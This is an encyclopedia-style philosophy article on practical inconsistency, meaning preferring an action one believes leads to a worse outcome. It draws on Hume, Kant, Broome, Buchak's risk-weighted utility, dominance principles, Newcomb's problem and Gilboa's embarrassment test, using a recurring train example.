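# Practical inconsistency: preferring the action one believes leads to the worse outcome

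## What is the inconsistency?

Practical inconsistency is a conflict among one person's attitudes. She prefers outcome A to outcome B, and believes that one action leads to A and another to B. She cares about nothing else in the two actions, yet she prefers the one she believes leads to B. Philosophers usually discuss this under the heading of instrumental rationality, the fit between a person's ends and the means she takes to them. Decision theorists approach it differently, because they commonly derive what someone should prefer among actions from what she prefers among outcomes.

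Ana is about to catch a train, and she prefers arriving at noon to arriving at three. She believes that the express arrives at noon and the local at three. She sees no other difference between them, yet she prefers the local.

Most people who hear this look for a missing fact that would explain Ana's preference. They may guess that the local runs along the coast, that the express is always crowded, or that she dreads the lunch that awaits anyone who arrives at noon. The case as described rules out all of these, so accepting any of them would change the case.

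### The parts of the combination

Write X and Y for the outcomes and A and B for the actions. The combination then has these parts:

- she prefers X (arriving at noon) to Y (arriving at three);
- she believes that A (the express) leads to X;
- she believes that B (the local) leads to Y;
- she cares about nothing else in A and B;
- she prefers B to A.

The conflict disappears if any one of them is removed. If Ana would rather arrive at three, the local suits her. If she thinks the express will break down and not get in until the evening, the local is the sensible choice. It is also sensible if she thinks it gets in at eleven and would like that even better. And if she prefers to take the express, there is no conflict.

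The condition that Ana cares about nothing else is needed because other concerns could make her preference consistent. Suppose she likes the view of the sea from the local. An outcome here is everything the agent cares about in what results from an action, described as finely as she cares about it. Ana is then comparing arriving at noon without the view to arriving at three with it. She can consistently prefer the second while also preferring noon to three when all else is equal.

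If Ana does not mind at all when she arrives, and still cares about nothing else, then she has no reason to firmly prefer the local. Such a preference would be odd, and some would call it a fault. But she would not be turning down an outcome she prefers, so it is not the conflict defined here.

"Preference" can mean two things. Arif Ahmed, in *Rational choice*, defines it through behaviour: someone prefers one thing to another if she is disposed to take it when the other is the only alternative. Ana would then pick noon if offered the two arrival times directly, and the local if offered the two tickets. Preference can also be a judgement that one thing is to be chosen over another. Ana then judges that she should choose noon and that she should choose the local. Her preferences conflict on either reading, provided that the same reading applies to both. If the reading shifts, so that Ana judges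 that she should choose the express but is disposed to board the local, the problem is weakness of will.

### What kind of fault it is

Calling Ana irrational could mean two things. *Structural Rationality*, by Kiesewetter and Worsnip, distinguishes structural rationality, the fit of a person's attitudes with one another, from substantive rationality, the responsiveness of those attitudes to the reasons for them. Someone who bets her life savings on a horse is probably substantively irrational, though her attitudes may fit together very well. Ana's irrationality is structural, and it has the features that Kiesewetter and Worsnip list. The problem lies in the combination of her attitudes, since none of them is objectionable alone. People who disagree about whether noon is a good time to arrive can agree that her attitudes conflict, and so can someone who has never seen the timetable and has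 no idea what evidence Ana has. The content of the attitudes hardly matters, since the same problem would arise with two medicines and two recovery times instead of the trains and arrivals.

These marks are not a perfect test. Kiesewetter and Worsnip mention John Broome's suggestion that a single belief of the form "p and not p" is structurally irrational on its own. They add that substantive failures can also involve combinations of attitudes, as when someone intends to go to a job interview tomorrow and also intends to wear swim shorts that day. Some philosophers argue that the two kinds of rationality are the same. If rationality requires people to respond only to the evidence they have, and that evidence consists of their own mental states, then responding to it means having mental states that fit together. Defenders of the distinction answer that this stretches "fit" too far. A baseball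 fan who overrates her evidence that the Orioles will win has a poorly supported belief, but none of her attitudes clash. Ana's attitudes do clash, however good or bad the evidence for her beliefs about trains, and that is enough to make her case one of structural irrationality.

The charge of inconsistency is serious only against someone who has her attitudes in mind. If Ana read the train times on Sunday, didn't think of them again, and preferred the local out of habit on Monday, that would be mostly a lapse of attention. The charge is more serious against Ana *on reflection*, when she has all her attitudes in mind at once: how she ranks the arrival times, what she believes about each train, the fact that nothing else matters to her, and her preference for the local. Reflection in this sense gives her no new information and doesn't change her tastes. John Brunero (2023) describes a similar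 case in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*. A swimmer intends to race tomorrow and believes that to do so he must intend to register, but he does not intend to register. Other people have pointed this out to him, he has had plenty of time to think, and registration is about to close, so he can no longer excuse himself by saying that changing one's mind takes a while or that he trusts himself to deal with it later.

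### Cases that look similar

A false belief does not make anyone practically inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a woman who intends to drink a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that contains petrol. She has every reason not to drink it, but given her belief that it is gin, mixing it with tonic fits her goal. Similarly, if engineering works have delayed the express until four and Ana takes it without knowing, her only mistake is about the train. In the original case, by contrast, all of Ana's beliefs may be true.

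Someone with odd tastes can be consistent too. Ana might prefer to arrive at three because she dislikes even numbers, and so take the local. Her reason may seem silly, but her choice fits her preference.

Cyclic preferences are more similar to this inconsistency. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples has preferences that many theorists call irrational, but they concern only outcomes and involve no belief about means. Ahmed distinguishes her from his target, the person whose choice of means frustrates her own ends. For example, someone chooses a restaurant that offers egg, ham and tuna sandwiches over one that offers ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad, although salad is the only thing she would choose from everything on offer at both. She can see by her own standards that something has gone wrong. On Ahmed's account, the person with cyclic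 preferences may have no such complaint against herself, and he is willing to count her as rational, though he acknowledges that most writers would not. One can agree with them and still accept that her problem differs from Ana's.

Weakness of will and practical inconsistency overlap, but they are not the same. A smoker who judges that he should not smoke, but lights up anyway, usually gets something he wants from the cigarette, so something else matters to him too. Ana, by contrast, gets nothing she wants from taking the local. She also need not be acting against her judgement, because she may never have formed a view about which train is best, or may have sincerely concluded that it is the local.

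### Hume and Kant

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume allowed that a passion can be unreasonable in two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person who acts on it may choose "means insufficient for the design'd end" because she is wrong about causes and effects. Either way, the fault, strictly speaking, lies in the false judgement. Tastes themselves cannot be criticised in this way. Hume wrote that he would not be going against reason if he would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or even if he preferred his own "acknowledg'd lesser good" to his greater. The last remark makes sense only if preferring something differs from judging it better, and by preferring Hume evidently meant a passion.

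Ana doesn't fit this scheme well, because if her beliefs are true, Hume has nothing to correct. He would probably have doubted that she could exist, since he held that once we see that a means is insufficient, our passions yield without opposition and we become indifferent to the actions we had willed as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this view with an example of Broome's. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that his only escape is through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He has no false belief, yet he is a very clear case of instrumental irrationality.

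Immanuel Kant located the failure in the will. In the *Groundwork* (1785) he held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensably necessary means that lie in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Christine Korsgaard amends this to the means he *believes* necessary, because nobody is incoherent for neglecting a means he has never heard of. Kant also called the principle analytic, meaning roughly that it follows from the idea of willing an end, and this has puzzled his readers. If nobody could will the end without willing the means, nobody could violate the principle. Kant took imperatives to apply to a will that can disobey, so he would have had no use for one here. It is easier to read the principle as saying that rationality *requires* anyone who wills the end to will the means.

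### Intentions and necessary means

Means-end coherence is the modern version of Kant's principle. In Brunero's formulation, rationality requires that if one intends to X, and believes that one will X only if one intends to Y, then one intends to Y. Someone who has that intention and belief but does not intend to Y violates the requirement, and can satisfy it by intending to Y, giving up the intention to X, or giving up the belief.

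Ana need not violate means-end coherence. If she intends only to get to the city, she doesn't need the express, because both trains go there. If she also intended to arrive by noon, and believed that only the express would get her there in time, she would also violate means-end coherence by not intending to take it. But she can prefer to arrive by noon without intending to. Jonathan Way explains in *Instrumental Rationality* why many philosophers now start from intentions. A person may want to finish a paper tonight and also want to see a film on its last showing. She will have to neglect the means to one of these, which is not irrational when she merely wants both, but would be if she intended both.

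The restriction to necessary means has a similar motive. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there is not obviously incoherent if she refuses to fly, since she may intend to take a cheaper trip by sea. Philosophers have had to narrow the requirement further. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing pain need not intend the pain. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork. Joseph Raz concluded that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

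Practical inconsistency avoids these restrictions because it is comparative. Ana ranks two options, and the clause that she cares about nothing else serves the same purpose as the word "necessary" does for intentions. Way observes that people are often, but not always, irrational to pass over the best means to an end: flying may be the best way from London to Paris, but a slower route may still be the rational one if it lets the traveller visit friends. With the clause in place, the visit can't be a reason separate from the outcome. If the traveller cares about seeing her friends, the visit is part of the slower route's outcome, and if she doesn't, it can't explain her preference.

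### Tenenbaum and Brunero on sufficient means

Sergio Tenenbaum has argued that the familiar requirement is too narrow. His book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) bases its theory of instrumental rationality on intentional action, the actual pursuit of an end, whereas other theories start from intentions or preferences. It claims that a person is irrational if she is pursuing an end and knowingly takes none of the means that would suffice for it. One such means is enough, so a donor who knows that she could give by posting a cheque or by leaving cash in a box meets Tenenbaum's requirement if she posts the cheque.

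Brunero's counterexample is Principled Patty, the new chair of a philosophy department, who wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on moral grounds. Instead she lobbies the dean's advisory committee and writes a detailed request, unsure whether either will work. She passes up the only means she knows to be sufficient, and she does not seem at all irrational.

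Tenenbaum anticipated such cases and answers that Patty, if she is rational, is no longer engaged in getting a hire but in a different action, *trying* to get one, for which lobbying is sufficient. Brunero raises four objections. First, Patty herself would say that she is after a hire, not an attempt. Second, ends that exclude each other may stop doing so once we redescribe them as attempts, which would leave Tenenbaum unable to criticise some people who hold both. Third, if Patty gets her logician, an observer would naturally say that she had been getting a hire, and Tenenbaum has to reject that description. The fourth objection, that the answer excuses too much, looks the most damaging. Phobic Patty could get her logician by walking over to Mathematics Hall and collecting some paperwork, but she has an intense phobia of the building, so she refuses to go and lobbies the committee instead.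 If mere unwillingness can turn a pursuit into an attempt, she is as rational as the original Patty, who acts on principle, and Brunero thinks that she plainly is not.

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, maintains the distinction. If a runner were really pursuing victory, and someone pointed out that he could guarantee it only by killing his competitors, he would have to kill them or give up that end. Tenenbaum suggests that the runner is in fact running as fast as he can and hoping that it works out.

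Tenenbaum also has a good answer about ends that exclude each other. In Brunero's example, the chair automatically joins the hiring committee once the dean approves a hire, so Patty cannot both get a hire and stay off the committee, although she could apparently *try* for both. Tenenbaum replies that she can try to stay off the committee only by trying to prevent the hire, and that trying for something is incompatible with trying to prevent it.

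He is less sure about the phobia. If fear has taken away Patty's control over her actions, he hesitates to call her either rational or irrational. If it has made her believe the building is dangerous, her belief is at fault. If the walk is so unpleasant that she has adopted the end of avoiding the place, her conduct may be instrumentally rational, and he thinks no theory should rule that out. The case can also be read as weakness of will, and he admits to misgivings about how his theory accommodates that reading.

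Sarah Paul's *Rational powers and inaction* questions an earlier step, Tenenbaum's decision to treat agents who know of a sufficient means as the primary case. This matters for an agent like Patty, who has only uncertain means left once she has ruled out blackmail.

Neither Patty is a counterexample to the definition that Ana illustrates, because we can't apply the definition until we have said what the agent cares about. Principled Patty cares about not being a blackmailer, so the chance of getting a logician is not the only difference that matters to her between a hire by blackmail and an honest attempt that may fail. Phobic Patty's case depends on whether she cares about the unpleasantness of the walk. If she does, it is part of the outcome, and she may prefer to be spared it even at some risk to the hire. If she doesn't, and she wants the logician and knows where the paperwork is, then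 she is in Ana's position.

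## When is the combination inconsistent, and when does it only look so?

Phobic Patty seems to choose against her own ends. Whether she, or anyone like her, is inconsistent depends on what belongs in the outcomes she is comparing. Some cases only look inconsistent because we have not described the outcomes as the agent sees them. In others, the agent is unsure what her actions will bring about, or she and her critic mean different things by "leads to".

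### Caring about the action itself

Honesty can matter to Ana just as the view of the sea did. Suppose she could save ten pounds by lying to the ticket clerk about her age, but she tells the truth. She prefers paying full price and being honest to paying less and lying.

An action can bring something about without causing it, so honesty can *result* from telling the truth, though that may sound odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of playing one measure of a sonata, which helps constitute playing the sonata. Ana's true answer is part of her honest dealing with the clerk in much the same way, so it can belong to the outcome.

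Fairness is harder to place, because it may not show up in who ends up with what. A parent has one toy and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, yet she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. The example goes back to Peter Diamond in 1967 and Mark Machina in 1989, as *Fairness risk preferences and independence impossibility theorems* notes. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, name the two recipients Robbie and Bobbie and lay out the options like this:

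| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Bobbie | Bobbie has it | Bobbie has it |
| Give it to Robbie | Robbie has it | Robbie has it |
| Toss the coin | Bobbie has it | Robbie has it |

However the coin lands, one child gets the toy, and the parent thinks it equally good whichever child that is. So nothing in the table could explain her preference for the toss. Her case is even closer to Ana's if finding a coin takes a minute. If she strictly prefers tossing, she will presumably still prefer it then, even though she knows beforehand that it will leave her slightly worse off than giving the toy to Robbie, whether the coin lands heads or tails.

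The table leaves out the children's chances. If she tosses, each child has a half chance of getting the toy. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. If it were worth, say, 0.6 of a toy, the toss would be worth 1.2 toys and an outright gift only 1, and the difference would easily outweigh the lost minute. They leave open whether we should write the chances into the outcomes or keep the outcomes simple and accept that a rational person can prefer an option that does no better however the coin lands. But if an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, it must include the chances. The parent is then comparing "Robbie has the toy and Bobbie never had a chance" with "one of them has the toy and both had a chance".

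This also explains why she doesn't keep tossing. Once the coin has landed heads, she could give Bobbie the toy or toss again. If she cared only about who has the toy and what chances remain, she would be in the same position as before the first toss and would keep tossing forever. She stops because both children have already had their chance.

### Can redescription excuse anything?

Ana could try the same defence. She could say that she is comparing "noon by the express" with "three by the local", rather than just noon with three, and that she prefers three by the local. But this defence would work for anybody. Whenever someone prefers B to A, we can include the action in the description of each outcome and then rank the outcomes to match. If every such redescription is acceptable, nobody is ever practically inconsistent, and the requirement rules nothing out.

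John Broome raised this worry about transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Filipović (2024) retells his example in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. His preferences are circular unless we count staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice as different outcomes.

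*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest, who has a similar excuse. He takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When only the two apples are left, he politely takes the small one, leaving the big one for his host.

Maurice and the guest both seem reasonable, but Herb, an investor in Filipović's paper, does not. His only aim is a higher return on his shares. Yet he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If Maurice may split "home", it is hard to see why Herb may not split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" and "Fiat when the alternative is Renault".

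Broome replies in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and he ties it to how good the outcomes are. If staying at home really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, and Maurice has his justifier. Which company Fiat is listed beside presumably doesn't affect how good it is to own Fiat shares. In another version of Broome's reply, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires us to be indifferent between them unless they differ by a justifier. On either version, some preferences are irrational however well they fit with the rest. Broome concludes that a follower of Hume, who refuses to call any preference irrational on its own, must accept that rationality doesn't constrain choices at all.

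This keeps the requirement from being empty, but the test is hard to apply. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice, if he stays at home, will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down real ones. To tell whether feeling silly counts as a justifier, we would have to know whether it makes staying at home worse, and that is hard to settle without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally prefer to avoid it. Broome's readers disagree even about the original story. Filipović takes Broome to allow the two ways of staying at home to count as different outcomes if the charge of cowardice is true, while Mamou takes the principle to imply that they are the same outcome.

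The more serious problem here is that Broome's test brings in substantive rationality. We could spot the clash in Ana's attitudes without judging her tastes, but to apply Broome's test we would first have to decide which differences between trains are worth caring about. Suppose she can't stand red trains, the express is red, and redness is no justifier. She would count as inconsistent for taking a green local, even though she is getting what she wants. Filipović asks why an agent should care about a constraint that would have him reject an alternative he values more, and there seems to be no good answer in the case of Broome's test.

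*Rational choice* discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit calls him irrational because the day of the week is no reason for his preference. Ahmed responds that lacking a reason to keep a preference is different from having a reason to change it. The man's tastes may be badly defective, but he can still choose in line with them.

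A more modest answer to the emptiness objection is to ask whether the agent cares about the difference. Mamou argues that decision theory assumes a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent, so the agent can't add a detail later just to escape criticism. James Dreier, whom Mamou quotes, would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering *because* of how it relates to staying at home. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but didn't care about that relation, they would be irrational.

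We can similarly ask Ana whether she would mind which train she took if both arrived at noon. If she wouldn't, then "noon by the express" doesn't describe anything she dislikes, and her defence fails. If she would still insist on the local, she evidently likes the local, and there was never a conflict.

Filipović thinks that tests of this kind are too permissive, since Herb does care about which shares appear side by side. But the description of Herb can be read in two ways. If a higher return is his only objective, the company Fiat is listed beside doesn't matter to him, and splitting "Fiat" misdescribes what he wants. If his hatred does matter to him, he has another objective, and he is getting what he wants, though he may be a very foolish investor. The same would be true of an Ana who disliked expresses only when they were faster.

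Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains and fail in others. For practical inconsistency, this seems worse than splitting outcomes, because we would have to say either that Ana's honesty at the ticket office was inconsistent or that the consistency requirement does not apply at ticket offices.

An observer who sees only Ana's choices can always invent tastes that fit them, and if a preference is only a disposition to choose, the only further evidence is more choices. So the observer may never be able to prove that she is inconsistent. But the requirement still constrains Ana herself if she can tell, on reflection, that she doesn't care which train she takes.

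### When the outcome is uncertain

So far Ana has been sure when each train arrives. Suppose now that the express gets in at noon, or at five if the line is blocked, while the local reliably gets in at three. She prefers noon to three, and only the express could get her there by noon. But we can no longer criticise her for taking the local on that basis alone, because she doesn't believe that the express will arrive at noon. We also need to know how likely a noon arrival is and how much the differences between the arrival times matter to her.

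The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose arriving at noon is worth 10 to Ana, arriving at three is worth 6, and arriving at five is worth 0. An express with a 70% chance of arriving at noon and a 30% chance of arriving at five is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than the local's 6. With a 50% chance of each, the express is worth only 5, and she should take the local. The two trains are equally good when the chance of noon is 60%.

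Whether Ana is inconsistent in preferring the local to the 70% express depends partly on where her utilities come from. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two views. Realists think utilities measure how strongly someone wants each outcome, which they could know without considering any gambles. Constructivists derive utilities from a person's preferences among gambles.

The constructivist view relies on theorems such as Leonard Savage's, which Ahmed summarises in his review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*. If someone's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities on which she always maximises expected utility (apart from the choice of the scale's zero and unit). For a constructivist, saying that three o'clock is worth 6 to Ana means that she is indifferent between the local and a 60% express. It would then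 be very strange for her to prefer the local to a 70% express, which has better odds than a train she likes exactly as much as the local. But if we know only that she prefers the local to the 70% express, a constructivist will conclude that three o'clock is worth more than 7 to her and find nothing wrong.

Lara Buchak thinks this way of fitting the numbers misrepresents some people. Alice and Bob would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. If we can use only utilities to explain his choice, we have to represent Bob as though extra money meant less and less to him.

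Matthew Rabin showed that if someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Plenty of people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one no matter how much they could gain.

Buchak argues that an agent reasoning about means has to make three judgements: how much she values each end, how likely each action is to achieve it, and how far to give up a guarantee of something decent for a chance of something better. Two people could agree on the first two and differ on the third, with each choosing what seems to her the best means to the same goal.

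Buchak represents the further judgement by a function r, which assigns each probability a weight between 0 and 1. For a gamble with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y that has probability p, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

REU = u(x) + r(p)[u(y) − u(x)]

The agent starts from the worst she could get and adds the possible gain multiplied by the weight. If r(p) = p, this gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives chances of doing better less weight than their probability, so she is cautious. For the 70% express, r(0.7) = 0.49, so its value is 0 + 0.49 × 10 = 4.9, which is less than the local's 6.

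| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Local, three for certain | 6 | 6 |
| Express, 50% chance of noon | 5 | 2.5 |
| Express, 70% chance of noon | 7 | 4.9 |
| Express, 80% chance of noon | 8 | 6.4 |
| Express, noon for certain | 10 | 10 |

With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. An express with a 50% chance of arriving at noon, 30% at three and 20% at five is worth 0 + r(0.8) × 6 + r(0.5) × 4 = 3.84 + 1 = 4.84, although its expected utility is 6.8.

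So if Ana weighs risk in this way, she can consistently prefer the local to the 70% express. But once the express's chance of arriving at noon passes about 77%, Buchak's rule favors the express too, and if a noon arrival is certain, both rules give the original verdict.

Adjusting the utilities can explain any single cautious choice, but some combinations resist it. Maurice Allais's famous example has two choices between lotteries:

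- a 10% chance of $5 million, or an 11% chance of $1 million;
- $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If nothing has utility 0, expected utility theory can't fit both preferences, because the first requires 0.1u($5m) to exceed 0.11u($1m) and the second requires the reverse. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² fits both if $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2. The 10% chance then has a value of 0.02 and the 11% chance 0.0121, while the certain $1 million has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.9901.

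Defenders of expected utility can include feelings such as regret in the description of the outcomes. Ana might regret turning down a sure arrival at three if she arrived at five. If that regret lowers the value of arriving at five from 0 to −4, the 70% express is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−4) = 5.8, and she should take the local after all. Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Buchak denies this in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. The redescription is clearly right for someone who expects to feel such regret, but for someone like Bob, who just wants to be sure of something, it seems to include a feeling he may not have.

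We can judge Ana without settling that dispute. To show that she is inconsistent about the 70% express, a critic must also assume that a rational agent values a gamble at its average, and that assumption doesn't follow from her preference for noon and her beliefs about the trains.

### Two kinds of dominance

Some choices under uncertainty look wrong however one weighs risk. Suppose another train runs on the same line as the express. In clear weather the express arrives at noon and the other train at three. In fog both arrive at five. The express *dominates by state*, meaning its outcome is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. If Ana cares only about her arrival time, she gains nothing by taking the other train in any weather.

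*Stochastic dominance* compares only the probabilities of payoffs. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a probability of reaching every level of payoff, and a higher probability for some level. Suppose two express trains on different lines each arrive at noon, or at five if delayed. The northern train has a 30% chance of being delayed by fog, and the southern train has a 20% chance of being delayed by a signal failure. The southern train stochastically dominates because it has an 80% chance of arriving at noon, against 70% for the northern train, and both are certain to arrive by five. But it doesn't dominate by state, because on a clear day with a signal failure the northern train arrives at noon and the southern train at five.

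Dominance by state directly extends the case of certainty. Ana may not know whether it is foggy, but for each kind of weather she can still compare the arrivals the two trains would bring. If one train does better in every state, preferring the other is effectively practical inconsistency, because she knows that she is passing up a better outcome, though not which one. If one train does better in some states and equally well in the rest, preferring the other means accepting a chance of a worse outcome with no chance of a better one.

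Stochastic dominance requires the further assumption that she doesn't care *which* circumstances bring her in at noon, so long as the probability is the same. This is very natural if she cares only about when she arrives. Still, if she prefers the northern express, the weather and the signals might turn out in her favor.

Both principles leave a lot of room for different attitudes to risk. Buchak's rule satisfies them, because raising the chance of a better payoff can only raise the value of the gamble. Kenny Easwaran's generalisation of the rule allows a preference for the option with the best worst case, or for the one with the best possible result, and still satisfies stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the local against the 70% express, since the express gives a better chance of arriving at noon and the local a better chance of arriving by three.

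Stochastic dominance may achieve more in other settings. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that, given enough background uncertainty, it can recover most of the plausible implications of maximising expectations while avoiding most of the problems that maximising expectations has with tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

Ahmed thinks that anyone drawn to dominance by state should accept something stronger. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y. One bet gives you X if a coin lands heads and a fee if it lands tails, and another gives you Y for heads and the same fee for tails. He finds it obvious that you should prefer the bet with X. Dominance by state doesn't establish this, because Y might win where X loses, and Buchak's theory permits the opposite preference. Ahmed's judgement is hard to resist, but it is related to the independence axiom. It concerns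 how a preference between gambles should carry over to larger gambles, whereas Ana's original case involved only outcomes.

### What does "leads to" mean?

Dominance arguments go wrong if we choose the states carelessly. Suppose Ana is late for the station and reasons that she will either catch the train or miss it. Running is unnecessary if she will catch it and useless if she will miss it, so she walks. She overlooks that whether she catches the train depends on whether she runs. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim gives the usual safeguard that states describe how the world might be *independently* of the agent's actions. But independence can mean either that the action has no effect on the state or that it gives the agent no evidence about the state.

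The difference hardly ever matters for trains. Boarding the express causes Ana to arrive at noon and is also good evidence that she will. What an action causes and what it is evidence for differ in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take a closed box alone, or the closed box together with an open one that contains $1,000. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. She cares only about money, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

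| | The million is there | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by its probability *given* that the agent performs the action. If she takes only the closed box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so that choice is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so that choice is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. So she should take only the closed box, and the same holds for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

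Causal decision theorists point out that the million is already in the box or not, and nothing she does now can change that. Let q be the probability she assigns, before choosing, to the million being there. Taking the closed box alone is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever q is, and it dominates state by state if independence means that her action has no effect on the state.

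Evidential and causal theorists can each describe the other as practically inconsistent. An evidential theorist can say that someone who takes both boxes prefers a million dollars to a thousand and believes that taking one box almost certainly leads to the million and taking both almost certainly leads to the thousand, yet takes both. A causal theorist can say that someone who takes one box prefers more money to less and believes that taking both leads to $1,000 more than taking one, yet takes one. Both charges rely on a belief about what the actions lead to that the person being criticized doesn't accept. Each person chooses the action she thinks is best, given her own understanding of what her actions lead to.

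The ordinary idea of a means favours the causal side. A means helps to bring about its end by causing it, being part of it or removing an obstacle to it, and taking one box does none of these for the million. Evidential theorists can reply that the agent wants to be rich, and that people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewarded people whom he expected to take one box, and that each of them could have left with $1,000 more by taking both.

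Andy Egan's Psychopath Button is a problem case for causal decision theory. A man can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like that, so long as he survives, and he is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would press. Because he is now confident that he isn't one, the expected effects of pressing are good, so causal decision theorists recommend it. Yet if he does press, he should expect to die. Egan relies on the widespread intuition that pressing is irrational. *Rational choice* answers that a convinced causal theorist can grant that his choice is unintuitive and still prefer whatever he thinks has the best effects. If so, the intuition may count against his theory without showing that his attitudes are inconsistent.

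Finally, suppose an accomplice has looked into the closed box. A familiar argument for taking both boxes, which Ahmed adapts to Allais's lotteries, is that the agent would want both whatever the accomplice reported, so she may as well take both without asking. An evidential theorist can resist this argument because, until the agent hears the report, her choice is evidence about what is in the box. Once she hears and believes it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, and taking both gets her $1,000 more on either reading of "leads to". If she wants only money and still leaves the open box, she is inconsistent on both readings.

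## Why does the combination fail by the agent's own standards?

Suppose Ana accepts that her attitudes conflict and asks why that should bother her. A good answer would rely only on what she already accepts: how she ranks the arrival times, what she believes about the trains, and what she is prepared to choose. Telling her that most people find her preference odd, or that decision theorists have a rule against it, would be a weaker answer because she may not care what either group thinks.

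### Gilboa's test

One way to do this is to let Ana judge her own case. In *Problems in Decision Theory*, Itzhak Gilboa (2011) calls behavior rational for someone if she does not wish to change it after hearing it analyzed. The analysis must not include new facts. If a woman regrets a bet after losing it, her regret comes from learning the result, and the bet may still have been rational. But if her preferences are cyclic and she regrets them as soon as a decision theorist points this out, they were irrational for her.

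In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) makes the test whether the agent feels embarrassment when shown an analysis of her choice. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested the word "embarrassment" to him. Gilboa adds that the agent must have been able to carry out the analysis herself when she chose. In principle, logic alone determines how to play chess perfectly, but nobody can do the calculation, and most players are not embarrassed by this. Framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words, are easier to recognise as mistakes. Gilboa reports that of the students who showed these effects in his many classes, none tried to defend their choices.

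Ana's case is much more like a framing effect than like chess, because she only has to combine preferences and beliefs she already has in mind. If she does so and wants to switch to the express, her preference for the local was irrational for her.

Gilboa admits that his definition has odd consequences. We can't tell whether someone is rational just by watching her choose, because we also need to know how she feels about her choices. Whether a choice counts as rational may vary with the person's education and culture. The definition can also favour people who don't understand the analysis. Gilboa imagines two people whose choices between Allais's lotteries violate an axiom of expected utility theory. A theorist explains the axiom to them. By Gilboa's definition, the one who understands it and wants to change her choice was irrational, while the one who doesn't follow the explanation and sticks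 to his choice was rational.

A commentator on Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, complains that the definition makes stubborn people more rational than thoughtful ones. Roy (2012), reviewing Gilboa's textbook *Rational Choice*, objects that such a subjective view has little normative force and reduces the theorems of decision theory to little more than tools for persuading people.

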